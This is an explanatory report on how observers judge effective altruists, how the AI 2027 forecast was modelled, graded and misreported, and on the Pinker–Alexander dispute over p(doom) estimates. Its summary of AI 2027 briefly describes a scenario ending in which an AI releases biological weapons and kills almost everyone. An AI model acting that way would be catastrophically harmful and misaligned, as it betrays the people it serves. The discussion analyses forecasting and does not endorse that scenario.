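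Montealegre and colleagues found a moral penalty where Everett and colleagues mostly found none, perhaps because Everett and colleagues varied who received the help, while Montealegre and colleagues varied how the donor decided. People may accept that helping distant strangers is good but still dislike a donor who seems to need a calculation before caring about anyone. The dislike isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone moved by distress will probably help a friend who is crying, whereas someone who calculates first might decide that the friend's problem isn't a priority. But how a donor chose between two charities is weak evidence of how they treat their friends.

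*Charity or Solidarity?* (2026) found that observers also thought less of donors who publicised their gifts, especially when the donors had given out of generosity. This is awkward for effective altruists who pledge a share of their income and hope others will follow, because a public pledge may persuade people to give but make the person who pledged less likeable.

### People trust those who share their answer

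Bostyn and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the idea that people distrust consequentialists in general. They recruited 1,400 North Americans and submitted their plan to a journal before collecting any data. Participants read variations of a story in which gas leaks into a hospital room and a doctor can save several patients by diverting it towards one soldier. They then decided how many of ten credits to entrust to partners who approved or disapproved of diverting the gas.

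How much participants trusted a partner depended far more on their own answers than on any detail of the story. Those who would divert the gas entrusted about 2.7 more credits to partners who agreed with them than to partners who didn't. Those who would refuse entrusted about 1.5 more to partners who also refused. Most participants favoured diverting the gas, so on average they trusted consequentialists more.

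The main analysis covered only 930 people, mostly because many had failed a comprehension question that Bostyn and colleagues later thought was confusing. Including everyone barely changed the results. The main study used one basic story, but they saw the same pattern in a pilot study with two other dilemmas, including one in which most people rejected the sacrifice. They think earlier researchers found general distrust of consequentialists partly because those researchers chose dilemmas in which most participants opposed the harm.

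If people judge charitable choices in the same way, Nora's reputation will depend heavily on who her neighbours are. Most participants in Everett and colleagues' studies would have helped the relative, so Bostyn and colleagues would expect them to judge her critically on average. Effective altruists might trust her more for the same decision. That would make it pleasant to spend time with people who reason alike, and it could add to the insularity that Carla Zoe Cremer criticised, even if nobody meant to exclude outsiders.

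Everett and colleagues found a less symmetrical pattern in a game where each player could cooperate with or betray the other. Participants who rejected the consequentialist answer cooperated with 73% of partners who also rejected it and 55% of those who accepted it. Consequentialist participants did not clearly distinguish between the two. Some suspicion of consequentialists may also be mistaken. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* (2018) compared reputation with behaviour. People who refused to sacrifice someone were no more trustworthy with money than those who agreed to, although participants expected them to be.

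People may also want different qualities in a friend and in a government. In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) asked 23,929 people in 22 countries during the pandemic about leaders who took sides in real disputes. Leaders lost trust if they accepted harm to some people to benefit more people, for example by giving ventilators to the young before the old. They gained trust if they wanted to send medicine wherever it was most needed instead of keeping it for their own citizens.

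Some participants also voted on who should control a charitable donation, knowing that the winner could keep part of the money. Their votes followed the same pattern as the ratings, so the preference for impartial leaders held even when money was at stake. The researchers ran the study in November and December 2020, when everyone faced the same threat, and voters might be less generous in ordinary times. Still, effective altruists may be better received when they advise a government on foreign aid than when they explain to their families why the money should go abroad.

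### Who finds these ideas attractive

Many people give, but few decide how to give the way effective altruists would. Schubert and Caviola (2024) note in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* that Americans donate about $500 billion a year and that 23% of them volunteer. They think the main problem is that much of this help does far less good than it could, rather than a lack of generosity.

Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The psychology of (in)effective altruism*, divide the obstacles to effective giving into two kinds. Some are gaps in knowledge, as when donors don't realise how much charities differ in effectiveness, or avoid a good charity because it spends a lot on administration. Others are motivational, because many donors see the choice of charity as a matter of personal taste. Better information can correct a mistake about administrative costs, but it won't persuade someone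 who gives to a cat shelter because they love cats and sees no need to justify it.

Experiments by Everett and colleagues give a rough idea of how many people accept impartial giving when it conflicts with family. Across their four studies, only 15% to 21% of participants thought money should go to charity instead of a grandson. When the choice was between spending a weekend with a lonely mother and rebuilding homes after a flood, 45% favoured helping the flood victims. These figures show how much agreement with impartial helping depends on who loses by it, but they don't measure support for effective altruism, which doesn't ask people to neglect their families.

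Agreeing that everyone counts equally was also a poor guide to how people judged a particular choice. Everett and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with demanding statements about helping others, such as that a person must sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life. People who agreed more objected less to putting strangers before a relative, but the correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. For statements about harming some people to help others, the correlation with views on the matching dilemmas was 0.62.

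## AI 2027 and how a probability forecast was read

Participants in the experiments on uncertain advice read each probability exactly as the researchers had worded it. People usually hear about a published forecast through headlines, podcasts or friends, any of which can leave out the probability. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which machines overtake humans in 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but that it would probably happen later. Several news outlets reported the story as a confident prediction of the date.

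### How the team wrote the scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to systems that take over programming and then AI research. Each generation helps build a more capable one. The story has two endings. In one, the company races ahead and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, which the team wrote later to show a more hopeful outcome, the company slows down.

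Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a shorter forecast of the years to 2026, which anticipated American controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier forecast could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style. Another author, Eli Lifland, ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program run by the think tank RAND.

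The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then threw away the finished draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and took comments from more than 100 readers. The AI Futures Project offered to bet with anyone who disagreed with a forecast, and to pay $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

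Kokotajlo and colleagues included so much detail because vague claims about the future are hard to check. However, each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole.

### What the timeline model calculated

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

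One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models extended the trend in AI time horizons measured by the testing organisation METR. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In early 2025 the longest publicly known horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, a compromise between the trend since 2019 (about seven months) and the faster recent one (3.5 months). Jurkovic's central guess for the horizon a superhuman coder would need was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years.

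The shape of the trend mattered even more. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The table shows when AI would reach various horizons under each assumption, starting from March 2025 and leaving out the model's smaller adjustments.

| Time horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
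|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| 10 years | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| 1 million years | Mid-2037 | Late 2028 |

On the accelerating curve, the doublings shrink so fast that even an infinite number of them would take only 45 months:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45

AI would therefore reach time horizons of any length before 2029. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, lists when time horizons become infinite as one of its topics.

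The other model began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work. For the ability to work without ready-made feedback, Jurkovic allowed three months at the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland allowed six, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 18. Lifland got his estimate by multiplying several guessed ranges together. A chatbot gave the result as about 0.8 to 45 months, and he kept it because it seemed roughly right.

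A computer then ran each model many times, each time picking a value for every input from its range, and recorded the resulting dates. The table gives the median, the date by which there is a 50% chance that a superhuman coder exists, with the 80% range in brackets.

| Forecast in April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
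| Model of the gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All the forecasts assumed no war, pandemic or deliberate slowdown. Lifland's overall date was later than either model's because he suspected the models had missed something. His date of 2030 was still earlier than the 2046 given by experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, though they used a different and broader definition of advanced AI.

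### The likeliest year and the median

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of a superhuman coder, and thinks it can't arrive before 2027.

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | |

If each later year has less than a 9% chance, 2027 is the most likely year, or the mode. But there is an 82% chance that AI does not arrive in 2027. The cumulative chance of arrival doesn't pass 50% until 2030, so 2030 is the median. The median is later than the mode because AI can arrive decades later than expected but only a couple of years earlier. In Lifland's original model of the gaps, the mode was 2027 and the median was December 2028.

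A scenario has to put its events on specific dates, and the most likely date is a reasonable choice. But choosing the most likely length for each step can make the whole scenario too fast, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a 50% chance of taking four months, a 25% chance of taking eight and a 25% chance of taking twelve. Adding the most likely length of each stage gives eight months, which has only a 25% chance of happening. The most likely total is 16 months, with a chance of about 31%.

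The team behind the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* published its doubts. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task "impossible" and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war. In his launch post on LessWrong, Kokotajlo described the team as highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". A footnote in the original version, preserved in a copy, explained that the scenario showed "something like our mode" and that the team's medians were somewhat later. But the title gave the year without that qualification. One defender of the title on LessWrong understood the worry that it would mislead people, but thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention.

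### How the date reached journalists and officials

Kokotajlo sometimes left out the uncertainty himself. In a newspaper column reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", although his median had by then moved to 2028. The trade site DIGIT also presented the arrival of a superhuman coder as a plain prediction.

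Some congressional staff and journalists took part in the team's tabletop exercises, in which the scenario begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. Players have to accept that date to take part. The exercises are a sensible way to practise for an emergency, but they give players no reason to consider how likely it is.

The worst confusion came after the team published a new model in December 2025. The Guardian reported that a "leading AI expert" had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and other outlets ran similar stories. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistakes in the coverage. Some reports implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Others compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of a new one, which made the change look bigger than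 it was, or attributed Lifland's settings in the new model to Kokotajlo.

The table compares only median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which the team defines as AI that at least matches top human experts at almost all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
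| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had slipped. Since publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years later, and Lifland's about four. But someone who compared the 2027 in the title with Kokotajlo's new median would have thought it had slipped by three to four years.

The team admitted it had not displayed its old medians or new modes very prominently. It had added a note about modes and medians to the scenario's introduction only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. One reader suggested using a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as American intelligence agencies do.

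### The dispute over a rough model

The most detailed criticism came from within effective altruism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the code as well as the argument. titotal noted that the model had only about 300 lines of code, which isn't necessarily a fault, and praised the team for being open to criticism. Lifland had checked the critique for errors before it appeared.

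Much of the critique concerns the accelerating curve. METR's data covered only a few years, and several curves could fit them while giving very different dates. The original model assumed that each doubling took 10% less time than the last and allowed no uncertainty in that figure, although it ensured that the accelerating runs finished early. The broader complaint was that invented numbers, fed through a simple simulation, can look like research. Running a simulation thousands of times shows what the guesses imply when combined, but it adds no evidence that the guesses are right.

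Lifland replied that the model was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see where the dates came from, criticise them and build something better. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis, or to have matched past data, before anyone used it to make decisions. Another forum member denied that a poor model is always better than none, since a formal model from a famous source can make people more confident in a mistake, and gave the example of the economist Paul Samuelson, whose textbook forecasts had Soviet output overtaking American output.

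Others agreed with parts of both views. *The practical value of flawed models* called the critique "phenomenal" but argued that imperfect models were still useful. Its author had already set the chance of accelerating growth to almost zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, was grateful for the critique's substance. But he thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, and he disliked the word "bad" in the headline. Davies, in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, made the separate accusation that the scenario repeatedly cites reports containing no evidence for its predictions.

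The model's later history supports both sides. In May 2025, Lifland revised it after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because he now allowed for research getting harder as the easy improvements ran out. In December the team disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In the team's example, research at the halfway point should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had made one median about nine months earlier.

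People could find these errors only because the team had published its model and not just a hunch. So a rough model can be better than none for people who read the code and argue about the inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic also added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. But most of the public heard only the date, and couldn't tell from it how rough the model was.

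### How the early predictions turned out

The scenario was detailed enough to check against events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an early review by a reader, found in autumn 2025 that the mid-2025 predictions had come true about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest to verify. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the team's own review, estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measurable predictions. The table gives some results from that review and from the one in August 2026.

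| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The leading American companies were within about two months of one another |
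| China's models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| China merges its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026 | The team saw no sign of this |

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have raised the overall grade to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The choice of forecast to compare against also mattered. METR's time horizons were growing slightly faster than in a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but only 66% as fast as on the graph the team had published, which contained an error.

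The AI Futures Project gave one of its lowest grades to its prediction of AI's effect on the speed of software research, though it said in a comment that the grade was arguably too harsh. After METR found that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced programmers down, the team had lowered its estimate of AI's starting point, so even rapid improvement from there fell short of the scenario.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. The team had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades don't cover quite the same predictions. The AI Futures Project considered the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The section's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey the team used, though the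 team now doubted that it had chosen a good measure.

The AI Futures Project also planned to track the story's figures for 2026, when the leading company earns $55 billion a year and reaches a value of $2.5 trillion. The team graded its own work, so it could have been lenient, but it published the individual estimates in a spreadsheet for others to check.

### The forecast returns to 2027

By early 2026 the team had begun to expect advanced AI sooner again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's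 best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the scores of the company's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

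Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. This may mean that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate was too high, or that something unlikely happened. Lifland and colleagues mainly explored how the model might have failed, and reached no firm conclusion. In August, Lifland had been glad that he judged 2030 more likely than his original model's date of December 2028. By November, he expected a more advanced system in 2027, so even December 2028 looked late.

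In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who at first endorsed METR's findings, came to think people were reacting too strongly. METR had measured progress toward automating AI research, which doesn't show that the resulting AI would soon surpass experts in every other field. Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the speed-up.

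Tadepalli also distrusted polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. By his calculation, even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was 40% of staff, which implies that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought the new evidence justified earlier dates, but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He advised against any plan that would work only if superintelligence arrived that year, or only if it didn't.

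This time, some of the press conveyed the uncertainty. The headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, in Defense One, which defence officials and contractors read, was that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gave METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 alongside the estimate of 1.9, and warned that the 80% was a subjective guess. The forecasters were less careful with their own headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although their post gave the probabilities.

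The end of 2027 will test the November forecast more severely than the original one. If no superhuman coder arrives that year, someone who had given it an 18% chance will have a Brier score of 0.03 on that question, while a reader who took the date as certain will score 1. If no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 60% chance will score 0.36, worse than someone who said 50%. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so nobody will be able to score it if companies and governments do slow down, as Lifland and colleagues are urging them to.

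## Steven Pinker, Scott Alexander and the probability of doom

Journalists often reported AI 2027's date without its probabilities. In September 2026 some writers repeated another forecast's 10% chance of human extinction but changed its date. That 10% was a p(doom), the probability a person assigns to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, both admirers of rationality, then quarrelled over whether such numbers mean anything.

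### From shorthand to Senate briefing

Rationalists and AI researchers had long used p(doom) to compare quickly how worried they were. In 2023 the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) rejects this label because nobody has measured anything.

The term reached a much larger audience when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a letter that Duncan quotes, he warned that the people building AI think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) counted over 110 million views for Coxon's post. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence,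 was about to gather senators for a briefing on AI's dangers.

Axios described AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that most people find foreign. Researchers in a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about something new. People outside heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The two readings are closer than they seem, because passengers would also refuse to board a plane if they learned that its engineers had no idea whether it was safe.

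The date attached to Hubinger's estimate changed within days. Shendruk quotes his "next decade" correctly but then describes the figure as the chance of destruction by 2030. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the same date, which may come from Coxon's letter. If the danger were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance for the decade would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

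People also mean different things by doom. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers to show that outside experts are worried, but the survey covered more than extinction. The table lists the survey's result alongside figures from Axios and Shendruk.

| Who | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
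| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | More than 95% | Human extinction |
| Over half of the surveyed researchers | At least 10% | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power |

Amodei's 25% could include many futures in which most people survive, so these figures don't show whether he fears extinction more than Hinton does. Hubinger's statement caused trouble, but it was the most careful of these statements by a forecaster's standards because it named an event and a deadline.

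### The challenge and the refusal

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is an unlikely opponent for a rationalist. He wrote a book called *Rationality* and says he supports effective altruism, at least in its "original, lower-case" version. When the New York Times published a critical article about Alexander, Pinker ranked Alexander's essays above 99% of opinion pieces in the mainstream press (Pinker, 2021, *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*).

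Pinker and Alexander already disagreed about AI. Pinker had expressed scepticism about AI catastrophes in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In 2022 he and Alexander joined an email discussion about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also took part, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities of GPT-3, an early model, and Pinker by its blunders.

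On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough, and offered to debate him anywhere, at any time, with an audience vote and a bet on the outcome. He also accused Pinker of repeating personal attacks, such as the claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that they can't be trusted because their lives are unconventional.

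Six days later, Pinker (2026) refused in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argued that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. His side had won the only one he took part in, but he thought nobody had learned much from it. He shared Alexander's respect for betting but thought that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and that an audience vote measures only persuasion. He apologised for any offence, denied ever calling Alexander names, and maintained that most stories of AI doom are preposterous. He wrote that, as rationalists, they should both be able to separate an attack on an idea from an attack on a person.

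Alexander had a precedent for staking money on a debate. One of his commenters took up a $100,000 bet over whether COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory, according to *Peter Miller*, an entry in an index to Alexander's blog. Judges accepted by both sides chose the winner. A similar panel would have answered part of Pinker's objection, though judges can't verify in 2026 whether AI will destroy humanity.

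### Alexander's reply

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on 6 October, Alexander (2026) conceded Pinker's main point, that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding the truth had not been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and wanted to read it back to him on a stage. Pinker had therefore described the rationalist norm correctly, and Alexander was knowingly setting it aside because he was angry.

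Alexander then answered Pinker's arguments. Pinker holds that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that people don't need a theory of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If models keep improving, they will eventually surpass humans, and he knows of no good reason to expect progress to stop just before that. He adds that abilities tend to be correlated. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

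This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence can't be compared, but it doesn't answer all of Pinker's argument. A system may have to wait for the results of a drug trial, however clever it is. The need for experiments could make an AI's progress slower and easier to notice, which matters to anyone trying to stop a disaster.

Alexander's case is stronger on past predictions. In 2022 he correctly expected later models to handle simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", but the length of tasks it can complete has since grown roughly exponentially on METR's measure.

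Pinker gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate his Brier score, and a critic who never states a number is harder to prove wrong. But these predictions were about what AI can do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up, forecasters who largely agreed about AI's future abilities disagreed enormously about extinction.

### Pinker's long answer

Pinker (2026) replied at far greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. The essay opens with the worse ending of AI 2027, which Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Pinker then reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and remarks that this makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

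Pinker notes that Alexander has given no dates for this. He adds that 2027, then six weeks away, was the scenario's most likely year, although its medians were later. He is right about the mode and the medians, but the forecasters gave 2027 as the date when AI would overtake humans. Even in the scenario's worse ending, humans go extinct three years after that.

The comparison with Rubio is funny because one number seems much more serious than the other. It also shows that Pinker doesn't object to probabilities for one-off events, since the 2028 nomination is one and his figure comes from the prediction market Polymarket. Unlike Alexander's estimate, that figure comes from traders with money at risk, concerns a question that will be settled by 2028, and can be judged by how often the market's past prices proved right.

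Pinker dismissed such estimates as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026). Robbins's piece, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, is a parody in the novelist's voice. It awards Pinker the win by two and a half points to one but complains that the two men hardly disagree about policy, since both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated. Robbins gives Alexander's odds as 25% to 30%, a narrower range than Pinker's.

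Pinker made his case on a podcast four days later. The episode notes for Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, list the source of "precise-sounding estimates" of extinction as one of the topics. Pinker and Alexander both think a rational person should match belief to evidence. Pinker takes this to mean that people should not put a number on a belief when the evidence can't support one. Alexander, like most rationalists, thinks people should give a number anyway, because they will act on some estimate whether or not they write it down.

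### Do unprecedented events have probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case against extinction probabilities. In 2024 they argued that policymakers should trust a probability only if something beyond the forecaster's opinion supports it. That support could come from three sources.

One basis for a probability estimate is a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of millions of other drivers. Another basis is a tested model, such as the physics astronomers use to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. A forecaster with neither might still have a measured record of being right about similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor find none of these for extinction by AI. In a passage Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters have no special knowledge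 that would make their "hunches" more credible than anyone else's.

Alexander has defended assigning probabilities to one-off events. His defence depends on treating a probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, a view statisticians call Bayesian. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper, calls the title phrase "odiously Bayesian".

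Suppose one coin is fair and another is bent, but nobody knows which way. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, even though people know much more about the fair coin. For the bent coin, 50% is the only estimate that doesn't favour one side without a reason, and someone can give it without claiming to know how the coin is bent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may likewise be admitting ignorance, but is still clearer than someone who says "it's possible".

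But the estimates for the two coins differ once someone tosses them. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads. For the bent one, a simple rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, which gives 11 heads in 12 tosses, or 92%. The original figure of 50% didn't show how easily the second estimate would move. A p(doom) has the same problem, which a forecaster can partly fix by saying how much a given piece of news would change the number, as participants in the tournament's follow-up study did.

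The coin example also assumes two equally plausible sides. Extinction has no such natural starting point, so reasonable people can begin at 0.1% or at 25%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable" while adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Both statements can be true, but together they give a government little reason to prefer 10% to 1%.

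### Which past cases count

Some sceptics think there is a reference class after all. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) places the 10% claim in a long line of failed prophecies. After the First World War a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving unavoidably towards nuclear war. Shendruk makes a similar point about religions, whose predictions of the end of the world have all been wrong so far.

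The failure of every past prediction of extinction is weaker evidence against the next one than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Mueller's examples are better evidence than Shendruk's, since most of Mueller's concern wars that some people would have survived. They are a fair reason to distrust confident prophets. But even after 100 failures in 100 attempts, the rule used for the bent coin gives a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%, that the next prophecy comes true.

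That calculation also puts warnings about AI in the same class as the other prophecies. People worried about AI compare it to the arrival of humans among other large animals, many of which died out. Neither comparison is absurd, and they give very different probabilities. The choice between them depends on arguments about AI itself, which a reference class can't replace.

### Why survival would settle so little

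Forecasters usually answer doubts about a probability by pointing to their scores, but this hardly works for extinction. The table shows the Brier scores that several hypothetical forecasters would get for each outcome, given their probabilities of extinction by an agreed date. The last column divides 99%, the chance of survival implied by a 1% forecast of extinction, by the chance of survival each of the others gave. This ratio shows how strongly survival would favour the 1% forecast.

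| Forecast of extinction | Score if humanity survives | Score if it does not | Support for 1% if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.94 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.24 to 1 |
| 33% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1.48 to 1 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 20 to 1 |

If humanity survives, forecasts of a 1% and a 3% chance of doom would get almost the same score, and the 1% forecast would look slightly better even if 3% had been the right estimate. Telling the two forecasters apart with any confidence would take a few hundred independent questions of the same kind. Survival would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's near-certainty but only slight evidence against Alexander's estimates, which lie between 20% and 33%. Alexander has also set no deadline, so it is unclear when survival would start to count against him.

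A forecaster's record on other questions might help if skill carried over to questions about AI, but Alexander gives a reason to doubt that it does. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), he writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that the usual methods seem to break down when the subject is AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI had solved one by October, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

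Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as proof that nobody has the relevant skill. Alexander stresses that the errors are all in the same direction, with forecasters repeatedly expecting too little of AI. This is a good reason to expect faster progress than forecasters predict, but a weaker reason to raise an estimate of the probability of extinction, because a more capable AI might also be better at preventing disasters.

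Harford, an economist and journalist, describes a partial way to test forecasts of doom. Philip Tetlock usually tests forecasts by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting, which is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death. He is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters also predict lesser disasters, starting at the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives. Observers will be able to count these, and a forecaster who misjudges small disasters deserves less trust about large ones.

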